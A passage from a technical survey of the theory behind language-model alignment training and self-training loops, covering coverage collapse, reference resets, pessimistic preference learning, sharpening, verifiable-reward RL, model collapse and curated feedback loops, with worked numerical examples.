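This form of collapse also requires partial credit. If every response to a prompt is either right or wrong, the expected reward on that prompt is the probability of a right response, so reward can't rise while coverage falls. Coverage can still fall on a prompt because of sampling noise, or because training on other prompts changes the shared parameters.

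### Resetting the reference policy

Huang, Jiang and colleagues propose a strong KL penalty toward a reference that is regularly updated to the latest policy. They call the general scheme Approximate Policy Mirror Descent (APMD). An exact round multiplies each response's probability by e^(ηr) and renormalizes, where r is the response's reward and 1/η is the weight of the penalty. The multiplier doesn't depend on how common the response is, so the best response gains probability in every round. After t exact rounds, the expected reward is within ln C/(ηt) of the maximum, where C measures the starting model's coverage and is larger when coverage is poorer. The bound grows only with the logarithm of C, so poor coverage loosens it slowly. With η = 1, the bound falls to 0.01 after about 180 rounds if C is 6, and after about 920 if C is 10,000.

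Real rounds are inexact, and their Theorem 3.1 allows for this. If every round ends close enough to its exact solution, the final policy after T rounds is within ln(2C)/(ηT) of the maximum. On most prompts, no policy along the way gives the best responses less than half their starting probability. The allowed error per round, measured by KL divergence, is

1 / ( 64 · C · T² · ln(eT) )

With C = 6, η = 1 and a target error of 0.01, T is 249 and the allowed error is about 6 × 10^−9, so the theorem still requires nearly exact minimization. For policies and rewards that are linear in fixed features, simplified versions of PPO and GRPO can reach this precision. The total number of gradient steps then grows in proportion to C/ε³, ignoring logarithmic factors and a factor for the size of the rewards. Practitioners commonly take only one to four gradient steps before the next batch.

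Resetting the reference speeds up training in a simulation where the second-best response is clearly worse than the best. The two responses have rewards of 1 and 0.8 and starting probabilities of 1/16 and 1/3, and another 100 responses have no reward. Exact gradient ascent reaches an expected reward of 0.99 at step 7,364 with a fixed reference, at step 2,911 with a reset every 100 steps, and at step 520 with a reset every 10 steps. The simulated policy is a table with 102 responses, so these numbers don't show how much resets would speed up training a language model.

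With repeated resets, the tilt toward better responses compounds until only the best remain, as in the earlier moving-reference loop. Resets therefore suit a math problem with one correct answer better than a task where developers want variety.

### When training improves coverage instead

Kim and colleagues reach a nearly opposite conclusion about on-policy DPO, which draws each new batch from the latest policy but keeps the original reference. They measure coverage by features instead of individual responses. A policy covers the target well if its responses vary enough in every feature direction where the target's responses vary. A rare response is then no obstacle if common responses carry the same information.

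Suppose the policy's parameters are within a distance r of the target's, and let C(r) be the worst coverage of any policy within that distance. After the next batch of n comparisons, the squared distance is at most a constant times C(r)/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the batch is large enough for the distance to shrink, C(r) shrinks too, so the next batch of the same size gives a more accurate result.

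Offline DPO keeps sampling from the starting model, so it doesn't get this benefit. To reach an error of ε from a distance R, it needs on the order of C(R)/ε² comparisons in the worst case, while on-policy DPO needs about the larger of R²/ε² and C(R)·ln(R/ε). If C(R) = 10,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.01, that is 100 million comparisons for offline DPO and 250,000 for on-policy DPO, ignoring constants. Both methods still need on the order of C(R) comparisons before they can learn much, so on-policy sampling doesn't make up for extremely poor coverage in the starting model.

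The two theories rest on different assumptions:

| | Coverage collapse (REINFORCE) | Coverage improvement (on-policy DPO) |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Exact rewards | Comparisons from a Bradley–Terry judge |
| Data | Exact gradients | Finite batches above a threshold |
| Each update | One gradient step | Exact minimum of the loss on the batch |
| Goal | Nearly maximal reward | The target set by a fixed KL penalty |
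| Allowed policies | Any table | Linear softmax within a fixed radius |

Whether online DPO with a fixed reference suffers coverage collapse depends on how the policy is updated. Huang, Jiang and colleagues warn that it is prone to collapse too, because it has the same solution as REINFORCE with a KL penalty, but two methods can reach the same solution by different paths. For a tabular policy, one gradient step with fresh samples on the squared-error version of online DPO they consider moves the scores in exactly the REINFORCE direction, so their warning is correct in that case. A learner that minimizes the same loss exactly jumps straight to the target and never visits the collapsed policies. Real training usually takes several steps per batch and falls somewhere in between.

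The fixed radius R also keeps the probability of any response from falling by more than a factor of e^(2R) from its reference value. Getting close to the maximum reward requires a weak penalty, which puts the target further away and makes R larger. The first batch that Kim and colleagues require can then grow like e^R. The theories are therefore consistent. In both, the resources needed to approach the maximum reward with a fixed reference grow exponentially in the worst case.

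Kim and colleagues also show that carefully chosen outside data can replace the starting model's coverage. If half of each batch comes from a fixed distribution designed to cover every feature direction, two rounds are enough, and the required batch size no longer depends on that coverage. But designing the distribution requires known features and a separate calculation over all responses for every prompt, which would be impractical for a language model.

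### Offline data and pessimism

With a fixed dataset, thin coverage also keeps the learner from telling a good response from a lucky one. Suppose a dataset compares each of 1,000 mediocre responses once with the same good response, and the judge prefers the good one 90% of the time. About 100 of the mediocre responses will still win. A learner that doesn't allow for chance and scores each response separately will rate those 100 above the good one.

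Ji, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play with Adversarial Critic*, point to classical results showing that such a learner can fail by a constant amount, with constant probability, when coverage is thin. A KL penalty limits the damage, but it also keeps the policy away from the best one. Their method, SPAC, relies on *pessimism*, which means giving a response little credit unless the data support it. Each round has two steps:

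1. A critic chooses a reward function that fits the preference data but rates the current policy's responses as low as possible compared with reference responses. A weight λ sets how much the fit matters.
2. The policy multiplies each response's probability by e^(reward/η) and renormalizes.

If the policy starts to favor one of the lucky responses, the critic can lower that response's reward while fitting only a single comparison slightly worse. Earlier pessimistic methods tried to find a lower bound on the reward of every response, which is too hard to compute for a large network. SPAC needs a pessimistic estimate only of the average reward of the current policy's responses. Ji and colleagues use the same substitution as DPO to merge both steps into one loss on the policy. A single round with a very large λ is DPO, and with λ = 0 the method becomes a version of SPIN with a linear loss.

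Their theorem bounds how far the expected reward is from the maximum, up to a constant factor, by

(C·κ + R) · √( ln(|Π|/δ) / n ) + R · √( KL(π_best ‖ π_start) / T )

Here n is the number of comparisons, T the number of rounds, R a limit on the size of rewards, |Π| the number of policies in the class, and δ the probability that the bound fails. The factor κ comes from the flat ends of the logistic curve and is about 150 when R is 5. C measures how well the data cover the best policy. The main advantage of pessimism is that the data need not cover every other policy. Still, if the best response has a probability of 0.0001 in the data, C can be as large as 100. The error shrinks only as 1/√n, so reaching the same accuracy then takes up to 10,000 times as many comparisons as with C = 1.

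The theorem also assumes realizability and applies to the mixture of policies from all rounds. In the same example, with R = 1 and three rounds, the last term is already 1.75 before constants, and the error cannot exceed 2.

Ji and colleagues ran three rounds with a fine-tuned Mistral-7B model and 60,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback. The table gives average scores on six benchmarks.

| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
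|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAC | 60.10 | 63.05 | 64.35 | 64.47 |
| SPIN | 60.10 | 62.68 | 62.34 | 60.57 |
| DPO, one run on all the data | 60.10 | 61.95 | — | — |

SPAC did best, but the experiment doesn't show that pessimism was the reason. SPIN used only the preferred responses from the dataset, while SPAC also learned from the rejected ones. The practical version of SPAC also replaced the critic's linear term with a logistic one and set λ to 1, far below the value in the theorem. Ji and colleagues take the near-zero loss in the third round as a sign that SPAC was close to convergence, but with logistic losses it could just mean that the model had separated nearly all its training pairs.

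#### A penalty that grows with the uncertainty

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) changes the penalty instead. It adds a χ² divergence to the usual KL term:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = ½ · ( Σ_y π(y|x)² / π_ref(y|x) − 1 )

Suppose a policy puts all its probability on a response with a reference probability of 0.0001. The KL divergence is 9.2, and the χ² divergence is about 5,000. With a penalty weight of 0.01, the KL penalty is 0.09, which is far less than the reward of 1 that the response might seem to earn by luck. The χ² penalty is 50, which is large enough to rule the response out. The number of samples needed to judge a rare response grows roughly in proportion to 1/π_ref, as does the χ² penalty, while the KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of 1/π_ref.

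Both kinds of caution stop the learner from favoring a rare response that only looks good, but they also make it less likely to move to one that really is good. These cases can be distinguished only with new data.

### What a model can gain from its own judgment

Some methods train a model on its own responses without outside feedback. This can't add information that the model lacks, but it sometimes helps. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain the gains as *sharpening*, which means moving probability toward responses that the model already scores highly. In their theory, the score is the response's log-probability under the model.

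The gain comes from making good responses easier to generate. Suppose a model starts a response with token A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. After A it chooses evenly among three continuations, and after B it always continues the same way. Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step, starts with A and produces a response with a probability of 20%, although the response that starts with B has a probability of 40%. Drawing ten samples and keeping the most likely one finds the B response 99.4% of the time. If the model trains on such selections until that response has a probability above 50%, greedy decoding will find it too.

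Coverage also limits this process. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples responses and reads off their probabilities needs a number of samples roughly proportional to C/ε² to sharpen the model on all but a share ε of prompts. C is the average over prompts of 1/π, where π is the probability the model gives its most likely response, whether or not that response is correct. Supervised fine-tuning on best-of-N selections essentially matches this limit if the model class contains the distribution of those selections.

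Reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can avoid the dependence on C. For policies that are linear in d known features, the number of samples needed then grows with d, while C can be exponential in d. The result requires one response to be more likely than all others by a clear margin. Exploration works here because even low-scoring responses can help identify which features matter.

The experiments support the idea within limits. Huang, Block and colleagues found that correct responses tended to be more likely than incorrect ones for every model and task they tested. They then trained models on the most likely of 50 samples per prompt. Compared with greedy decoding from the original model, Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy rose by 19.2% on MATH, a set of hard math problems, by 12.5% on a logic task and by 1.8% on GSM8K. Mistral-7B's accuracy on MATH rose by 8.9%, with an uncertainty of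 5.6. These are relative gains from the best checkpoints, on tasks where choosing the most likely sample had already worked well without training, so typical gains are probably smaller.

Drawing more samples sometimes lowered accuracy. With weak models, likelihood was a poor guide to correctness. In other cases the most likely responses were short ones that skipped the reasoning. Sharpening makes such responses more likely too, and over many rounds the model can stop producing rarer good ones.

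### New solutions or old ones made more likely?

Math and programming tasks allow *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer. This feedback adds information from outside the model, so training could in principle go beyond sharpening. Researchers test this with *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct. If training only makes existing solutions more likely, pass@1 should rise, but pass@k for large k should not.

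*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after RLVR across several model families, sizes and training algorithms. It concluded that the base models already contained all the reasoning paths of the trained models. Standard RLVR often raised pass@1 but either left pass@k at large k unchanged or lowered it, because the trained models could no longer solve some problems.

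Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, and after training it solves the first 90% of the time and the second 0.01% of the time. Pass@1 rises from 2% to 45%, while pass@256 falls from 99.4% to about 51%. The trained model is much better for a user who samples once, but it may be worse for a developer who wants to continue training, because it almost never produces a correct answer to the second problem that it could learn from.

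*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies this missing signal as the obstacle. Standard RLVR learns from sampled attempts, so when no attempt is correct, it has no successful reasoning to reinforce. The model therefore learns nothing from the problems that most require new reasoning. The paper argues that a curriculum, which controls the order or difficulty of the training problems, can overcome this limit. That is plausible for a network, though not for a table, because a network shares parameters across problems. Training on an easier problem could raise the probability of a useful step on a harder one from one in a million to one in a hundred, and ordinary sampling would then find it.

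Huang, Jiang and colleagues cite ProRL, a 2025 project whose developers claim that training for much longer than usual and periodically resetting the reference policy expands what a model can reason about. The earlier negative result is therefore best read as a finding about standard RLVR on the models of early 2025, not as a general limit on reinforcement learning.

Part of the disagreement is about what pass@k measures. If a model gives every response nonzero probability, no solution is ever formally new, and pass@k approaches 100% as k grows, so the result depends on the k the researcher chooses. Suppose training raises a solution's probability from one in a million to one half. The solution will almost certainly appear new in a test with 256 samples, but not in one with ten million. For someone who can draw only 256 samples, it is more useful to call the solution new.

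Lucky guesses also raise pass@k when k is large. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a model that guesses at random has a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. The problem is worse when there are fewer possible answers. In the sharpening experiments, nearly every model produced a correct answer at least once in 50 samples, but some tasks had only two or four possible answers, and random guessing would have done almost as well on those. A base model's high pass@k is therefore weak evidence that it had a valid solution unless someone also checks the reasoning. By inflating the base model's score, lucky guesses could also hide real progress by the trained model.

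## Sampling error when a model trains on its own output

A response that one batch misses can appear in the next, as long as the model still gives it some probability. But if each new model learns only from the previous model's output, a missed response may never reappear. Researchers call the progressive loss of variety or accuracy in such loops *model collapse*. One cause is sampling error, the random difference between a distribution and a finite sample drawn from it. The error in one round may be negligible, but errors accumulate because nothing in the loop corrects them.

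### Two small loops

The simplest loop fits a Gaussian (a bell curve) to n samples, draws n new samples from the fitted curve, and repeats. The maximum-likelihood fit measures spread around the sample's own mean, which lies closer to the samples than the true mean does. On average it therefore underestimates the variance by a factor of 1 − 1/n, and the underestimates multiply:

expected variance after t rounds = (1 − 1/n)^t · original variance

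| Samples per round | Variance left after 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 100 | 90% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 99% |

A typical run keeps less variance than these averages. With 100 samples per round, the median run keeps only about 13% of its variance after 100 rounds. The average is 37% because a few runs with a large variance raise it. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the average, but the median run still falls to about 36%.

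The fitted mean also moves at random each round. After 100 rounds, its squared distance from the original mean is, on average, 63% of the original variance, which equals the variance the curve has lost. If the loop runs forever, the curve shrinks to a single point, and the points from many separate runs are spread as widely as the original data.

A rare category can disappear much sooner. Suppose 1% of outputs belong to some category, and each new model copies the proportions in 100 outputs sampled from the last one. The first 100 outputs miss the category 37% of the time. When that happens, the category can't return, because the next model gives it zero probability. After ten rounds, it has disappeared in about 84% of runs. Its average share across all runs is still 1%, because it has become more common in the runs where it survived.

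With a larger sample of 10,000, the loop almost never misses a 1% category in one round, but it misses a 0.01% category 37% of the time. With unlimited samples, the Gaussian would not lose variance and the category would not disappear, so a proof based on the population loss leaves out both effects.

### Why a closed loop ends at one point

Borkar proves a general version of this result in *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training* (2025). A category's share in the next sample equals, on average, its current share. This makes the share a *martingale*, and a martingale that stays between fixed limits must eventually settle at some value. The share can settle only at zero or one, because at any value in between, such as 30%, the next sample will probably contain slightly more or less. The same holds for every category, so the loop ends with all its probability on a single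 output. Under plain resampling, this takes a finite but random number of rounds.

The final output is random. A response that starts with a 1% probability has a 1% chance of being the one that survives, so the loop doesn't favor good responses or even reliably pick the most common one.

The proof assumes the model reproduces its training sample exactly. A language model also generalizes from the sample, so it might recover a missing category from similar examples. Generalization can also introduce errors that the proof doesn't cover.

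### Fresh and accumulated data

Borkar shows that if some samples always come from the original source, the distribution keeps fluctuating instead of collapsing, and its long-run average is the original distribution. He calls this "degeneration" because the samples are noisier than real data.

In the category example, suppose each of the 100 samples has a 10% chance of being real. If the 1% category disappears, each later round has about a 10% chance of bringing it back. In the long run, the variance of the category's share is about five times as large as in 100 real samples. Without real data, it would be 100 times as large as in 100 real samples, because the share would end at either zero or one.

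Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Perspective*, study a loop that mixes the original dataset into every round. Their bound on the error from the drifting distribution contains the factor

( 1 − (1 − α)^i ) / α

where α is the share of real data and i the number of rounds. With α = 0.1, the factor is 6.5 after ten rounds and never exceeds 10. As α approaches zero it approaches i, so the bound grows with every round. The factor multiplies the error made in a single round, and a small constant share of real data is enough to keep the total bounded.

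The full bound also requires *recursive stability*, meaning that replacing one original example has little effect on the model many rounds later. Fu and colleagues prove this for transformers that learn from examples in their prompt, but not for ordinary training of a language model. They also find that adding more synthetic data helps each model generalize from its mixed dataset but increases the drift between rounds, and that the best amount is larger when real data are scarce. Reusing the same real examples can't restore a category that the original dataset missed, whereas fresh data could.

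Another option is to keep all the old data. Suppose every round adds n samples to a growing pool, and the model fits the whole pool. When a new batch joins t earlier ones, it makes up 1/(t + 1) of the pool. The variety lost in that round is proportional to 1/(t + 1)², so the total loss is finite. With batches of 100, the Gaussian or category loop would lose less than 1% of its variance over any number of rounds, even if only the first batch is real. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (Zhang, Du and Luhan, 2026) cites several studies in which accumulation prevented complete collapse in Gaussian fitting and diffusion training.

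### Errors that larger samples don't remove

Two 2026 papers on diffusion models analyze other errors that build up when a model trains repeatedly on its own output. A diffusion model turns random noise into an image by removing the noise in small steps. At each step, a network estimates the *score*, which is the direction in which the data become more probable.

*Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) shows how errors in the score accumulate when a share α of each round's data is fresh. If the errors are small, the total divergence from the real data after N rounds is proportional to

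Σ (1 − α)^(2(N−1−k)) · (score error in round k)²

apart from a bias term. With 10% fresh data, an error made ten rounds ago still has 12% of its original weight. With 50% fresh data, it has about one millionth. If every round makes the same error, the sum at 10% fresh data levels off at about 5.3 times the error of one round, close to the fivefold variance in the category example.

The theorem treats two sources of score error together, limited data and the network's limited accuracy. Only the error from limited data reliably shrinks as the dataset grows. If either error persists from round to round, the divergence can't fall to zero.

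*Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) identifies an error that remains even with a perfect score and unlimited samples. Developers stop removing noise slightly early because the score becomes unstable near the end, and this leaves a little noise in every image. The next model learns that noise as part of the data and adds its own. If a share α of the training data is fresh each round, the loop converges at an exponential rate to a mixture in which a share α of the outputs has picked up noise once, α(1 − α) twice, α(1 − α)² three times, and so on. With 10% fresh data, the average output has picked up noise ten times.

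As the share of fresh data approaches zero, the limit approaches pure Gaussian noise. Sampling error does the opposite and concentrates all the probability on one output. Stopping closer to the end in each successive round reduces the blurring, but larger samples don't. The paper proves that the compounding disappears if the stopping time shrinks to zero.

The sampling temperature can cause a similar systematic error in language models. At a temperature of 0.8, a model raises each token's probability to the power 1.25 and rescales the results. If a one-token answer starts at 60% and its only alternative at 40%, ten rounds of exact training on these outputs would raise the first answer to about 98%, even with unlimited samples.

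### Losing the typical examples of a rare group

Zhang, Du and Luhan tested how sampling error combines with the behavior of real networks. In their main image experiment, 20% of the training images show bags and the rest show T-shirts. Each round trains a new model on 128 images, some fresh and the rest generated by the previous model. A classifier counts the bags and identifies a "core" of typical ones, those it recognizes at least as confidently as the median real bag. A run fails if the core's share of the output after six rounds is less than half its share of the real data.

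To forecast the failure rate, they trained models for a single round on datasets with different numbers of bags and recorded how the outputs changed. They then combined these results with the exact probabilities of drawing each number of bags. For comparison, they calculated what would happen if every model copied the proportions in its training data. In some settings, they added noise to the codes behind the generated images before using the images for training.

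| Fresh images per round | Added noise | Runs that failed | Forecast from single rounds | Forecast from copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | No | 42.2% | 35.0% | 21.7% |
| 72 | No | 8.9% | 10.9% | 3.7% |
| 72 | Yes | 35.4% | 34.6% | 21.0% |
| 112 | Yes | 7.8% | 10.3% | 4.7% |

The forecast from copying is roughly the failure rate that sampling error would cause in a table. Without added noise, the networks failed about twice as often, so sampling error alone doesn't account for all the failures, even with only 128 images per round. The networks' responses to their training data made the loss worse.

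Counting the images classified as bags would have missed much of the damage. With 72 fresh images and added noise, the classifier still labeled more than 20% of the outputs as bags after six rounds, but the core had shrunk to 57% of its original share. Without noise, the core kept 82% of its original share. The noise turned some T-shirts into images that the classifier took for bags and made typical bags less typical.

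In tests with two-dimensional data, the forecasts worked for nine of ten types of model, with average errors of 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points. They were off by 16.4 points for a standard version of DDIM, a diffusion sampler, because it produced more outliers in every round. Single-round tests can't detect a problem that develops only over several rounds. The datasets were tiny compared with those used for language models, so the failure rates don't apply to language models, but the distinction between a group's size and its typical members probably does.

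### Loops in which people choose the outputs

In a *curated* loop, people or a reward model choose which outputs to keep. Ferbach and colleagues proved in 2024 that such a loop raises the expected reward and converges. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) extends the result to raters who disagree.

In each round, the model generates K candidates, and a person chooses one with probability proportional to e^reward. The next model fits the chosen outputs exactly. If K is 2, each response's new probability is its old one times twice its win rate against the current model:

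π_next(y) = π_t(y) · 2 · P(y ≻ π_t)

The table applies this rule to the earlier example with three responses, whose rewards are 0, ln 2 and ln 6.

| Round | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 1 | 50% | 34% | 16% |
| 3 | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| 5 | 9% | 28% | 63% |
| 10 | 0.05% | 2% | 98% |

The limit is the starting policy restricted to the responses with the highest reward, so the loop in the table ends with only c. If several responses tie for the highest reward, they keep their original relative probabilities. The proof assumes that the starting model gives these top responses a positive probability, and shows that KL(π_limit ‖ π_t) never increases and eventually reaches zero.

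The model can therefore converge and still lose variety, because the theorem measures the distance to the limit, and the limit itself has little variety. As the number of candidates grows, the update approaches the moving-reference loop, which multiplies every response's probability by e^reward and rescales. In that loop, the average of e^reward rises each round by its variance divided by its mean, so improvement depends on differences between the outputs and stops once all the remaining outputs are equally good.

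These results describe an exact learner with unlimited samples and no restriction on its policies. A loop with finite samples would lose even more variety. Selection doesn't favor any of the tied responses, so their proportions would drift at random, as in the category example, until only one remained.

#### Raters who disagree

Zhao and colleagues add a random term to the reward of each candidate, as if a different person scored each one. With unlimited candidates, the loop favors the response with the highest average of e^reward, which may not be the one with the highest average reward.

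The number of responses shown to each rater can determine which response takes over as a model trains on its own output. Suppose everyone gives response A a reward of 1, while 10% of people give response B a reward of 4 and the others give it 0. A has the higher average reward, 1 compared with 0.4, but B has the higher average of e^reward, 6.4 compared with 2.7. B takes over if each rater sees enough responses. If each rater sees only two, A beats B 66% of the time and takes over instead.

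The limit is also unstable without reference data. If two responses have equal rewards, raising one reward by 0.001 changes the limit from a mixture to a single response. This hardly matters in a short run, since even with unlimited candidates the favored response would take about 4,600 rounds to go from 50% to 99%.

Mixing in a share α of data from a fixed reference prevents complete collapse. For a finite number of candidates K, Zhao and colleagues prove exponential convergence to a single limit if α is greater than (K − 1)/K. This threshold is 50% with two candidates and 80% with five. They do not establish whether the loop also converges with a smaller share. With unlimited candidates, any positive share is enough in the three-response example. The limit is about 7% a, 4% b and 88% c with 10% reference data, and about 35% a, 21% b and 44% c with 50%.

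Unlike a KL penalty, mixing data ensures that every response keeps at least α times its reference probability, however low its reward. If the reference gives an unsafe response 1% of the time and α is 0.5, curation cannot reduce that probability below 0.5%.

#### Changing preferences and interacting models

People's preferences may also change as they see more of a model's output. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, model this by letting preferences move toward the average features of that output. Without reference data, every output can become a stable end point if it differs from the others in the features that people care about. An output with a large enough initial advantage becomes more common, people come to prefer it more, and eventually the model produces nothing else. The loop converges, but the end point depends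 on where the loop started and may not match what people originally wanted.

With enough reference data, training reaches the same end point wherever it starts, but the proof requires a lot of that data. With the constants in the paper's sensitivity lemma and a moderate choice strength of τ = 1, curated outputs could make up only about 0.7% of the training data, even if preferences were fixed. Under Zhao and colleagues' argument, they could make up as much as half when preferences are fixed and there are two candidates, so the stricter limit probably comes from the proof technique.

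*When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) considers two models that train on each other's output, such as one that captions images and one that draws images from captions. The pair converges if both models use enough real data. But more curation of one model can make it less aligned with its own users, which doesn't happen in a single-model loop. Curation changes the first model's output, which changes the second model, which changes the data the first model learns from. If the two groups of users want different things, this feedback can outweigh the direct benefit of curation. The convergence proof assumes strongly convex losses, which deep networks don't have.

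### When the model supplies its own reward

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* gives one of the few guarantees for repeated rounds with finite samples. The reward in its theorem is not the model's judgment of quality but the log-probability that the current model gives a response. Training then minimizes a squared error between the implicit reward differences and these log-probability differences. With unlimited data, one exact round gives

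π_next(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x)^(1 + 1/β)

This is the sharpening described earlier, repeated every round. The theorem requires β to be at most about 1/√n, which is 0.01 for 10,000 samples. At that value, one exact round raises every probability to the power 101. If two responses start at 60% and 40%, the second ends the round with a probability below 10^-17.

The theorem bounds the share of prompts on which the final model gives its own favorite response a probability of 1 − δ or less. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound after T rounds is

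( 1 / (γδ√n) ) · [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ]

Here n is the number of samples per round, and κ₀ is the starting model's coverage, the same average of 1/π as in the sharpening results. The constant c is the lowest probability of any favorite response on any prompt in any round. The margin γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between a favorite response and the runner-up.

Larger samples reduce the bound in proportion to 1/√n. The κ₀ term shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, which the paper interprets as overcoming a poor starting model. But c includes the starting model's lowest probability, so κ₀ can't exceed 1/c, and the κ₀ term is never larger than the first term in the brackets. Further rounds can therefore at most halve the bound. This limit, which the paper doesn't mention, weakens its explanation of why repeated rounds help.

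The remaining term can be large. If the favorite response has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 90%, its total probability is about 0.003%, so 1/√c is about 194. With γ = 1 and δ = 0.5, reducing the bound to 10% takes about 15 million samples per round, before constants and logarithms.

The theorem still assumes exact minimization and realizability. It also requires the confidence c and the margin γ to stay above zero throughout training, so it assumes part of the stability it is meant to explain. A version for linear softmax models replaces the size of the model class with the number of features, but no version covers transformers.

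More fundamentally, the theorem defines success as confidence in the most likely response, whether or not that response is correct. A model that always gives the same response to a given prompt meets this standard perfectly, though by any measure of variety it has collapsed, and the paper describes the result as a safeguard against collapse. As with sharpening, greater confidence helps only if the most likely response is usually a good one.

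### Ten generations of two language models

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, trained LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B on their own output for ten generations. In each generation, the current model wrote 50,000 continuations of short prompts, which supplied the training data for the next. They compared three ways of choosing the data: keeping everything, keeping a random 70%, and keeping the 70% that a larger model scored highest on question answering, logical consistency and summarization.

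Their main measure, systematicity, is the correlation between how similar sentences are in meaning and how similar they are in grammatical form. They also used the COGS benchmark to test whether the model could handle new combinations of familiar words. The table gives results for LLaMA-2.

| Measure | Original text | No filter, generation 10 | Random filter, generation 10 | Task-based filter, generation 10 |
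|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematicity | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| COGS accuracy | 0.34 | 0.21 | — | 0.41 |
| Share of regular verb forms | 0.62 | 0.87 | — | 0.71 |

Without a filter, systematicity rose to 0.47 in the third generation and then fell, so a short test would have shown an improvement. The rarest quarter of sentence structures kept 32% of its original diversity, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. Mistral-7B gave similar results.

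Random filtering made no significant difference, so the benefit of the task-based filter came from which passages it kept. But that filter didn't stop the losses completely. Systematicity peaked at 0.51 in the fifth generation before falling to 0.48, and irregular verb forms declined by 15%, compared with 43% without a filter. The theory of curated loops predicts some narrowing. An exact learner that kept the best 70% ten times would end up with the top 3% of its original outputs.

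Simple resampling can't explain most of the damage. If each passage counts as one sample, ten rounds with 50,000 samples would remove only 0.02% of the variance in the Gaussian example. The models also generated text at a temperature of 0.8 and excluded the least likely tokens, which shifts probability toward common forms at any sample size. In further tests, lowering the temperature and using only 5,000 passages each made systematicity peak earlier. Both systematic distortion and limited data seem to matter, though the experiment doesn't measure their separate contributions.

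Guo and colleagues restarted training from the same original model in every generation. This isolates the effect of the data, but alignment methods usually continue from the latest model, so changes to the parameters can also build up.

### How closely alignment training resembles these loops

Most of the alignment methods covered so far are not closed loops. SPIN uses a fixed set of outside demonstrations, and SPPO uses new prompts and a separate judge. Both ran for only a few rounds, while the Gaussian loop with 100 samples takes about 70 rounds to lose half its variance.

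A model that copies the proportions in its sample gives zero probability to any category the sample misses. DPO and SPPO instead adjust the probabilities of sampled responses relative to an earlier policy, so a response missing from the batch doesn't drop to zero, although shared parameters may make it less likely. Methods that fine-tune directly on selected outputs, such as STaR, are closer to the loops in this section, and a model that learns only from its own log-probabilities is even closer.

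Curated loops are the better comparison for methods with a judge, because selection changes the policy even when sampling error is negligible. The speed of that change depends on the method. If the next model exactly fits the preferred output from each pair, no response can become more than twice as likely in one round, or eight times as likely in three. A DPO step with a small β has no such limit, so it can remove most of a model's variety in a single round.

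## Which failures explain plateaus, drift and degradation

Lost variety, wrong labels, unstable optimization or a reward that doesn't measure what the developers want could each make a training run stall or get worse. Real runs usually violate several of the convergence proofs' assumptions at once, so finding one violated assumption doesn't show that it caused the failure.

### When an assumption explains a failure

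A broken assumption explains a failure if relaxing the assumption predicts the pattern developers observe, including its size and timing, and restoring it removes the failure. Depending on the assumption, restoring it could mean using more samples, a larger model, longer optimization, fresh data or a better judge.

The first test sometimes needs only a calculation, like the one that ruled out plain resampling as the main cause of the decline in Guo and colleagues' ten-generation experiment. The second test requires an experiment that changes only one thing. When Zhang and Ranganath replaced a learned reward model with a perfect judge, win rates got worse, so the reward model's inaccuracy was not what limited those runs.

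A remedy can work without showing what caused the failure. Early stopping helps with any failure that grows over time, so its success does little to narrow down the cause. Many remedies for self-play also change the data, labels and reward together, which makes it hard to tell which change helped.

| Symptom | Candidate causes | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and training reward both level off | The model reached its target, the optimizer is stuck, or good responses are too rare to sample | Measure the distance to a known target, try larger batches and new seeds, then add known good responses to the data |
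| Scores fall while training reward rises | Overfitting, wrong labels or a flawed judge | Continue with new data and the same judge, then with the old data and true labels |
| Scores and training reward both fall | Steps that are too large, noisy gradients or interference between responses | Continue with smaller steps, then with larger batches, then with fewer similar responses in each batch |
| Scores swing between rounds | Circular preferences, a moving opponent or sampling noise | Freeze the opponent, then increase the batch size |
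| Variety shrinks while average quality holds | A target with little variety, sampling error or a low sampling temperature | Calculate the exact solution, then change the sample size and the temperature separately |
| New problems stop helping | A flawed reward for writing problems, repetition or a model that is too small | Supply outside problems, then repeat with a larger model |

Ideally, each test starts from a checkpoint saved near the peak, so that the runs being compared share the same history.

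### When one model writes the problems

In some self-play systems, one model, the writer, produces problems, and another, the solver, tries to solve them. Both train by reinforcement learning, and sometimes they are the same network with different prompts.

R-Zero, a 2025 system that many later papers use as a baseline, has no outside problems or answers. The solver answers each question several times, and its most common answer becomes the label. If a share s of the answers match that label, the writer's reward is

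min(s, 1 − s)

minus a penalty for questions worded like others in the same batch. The reward is highest when half of the answers agree, which is meant to select questions of moderate difficulty.

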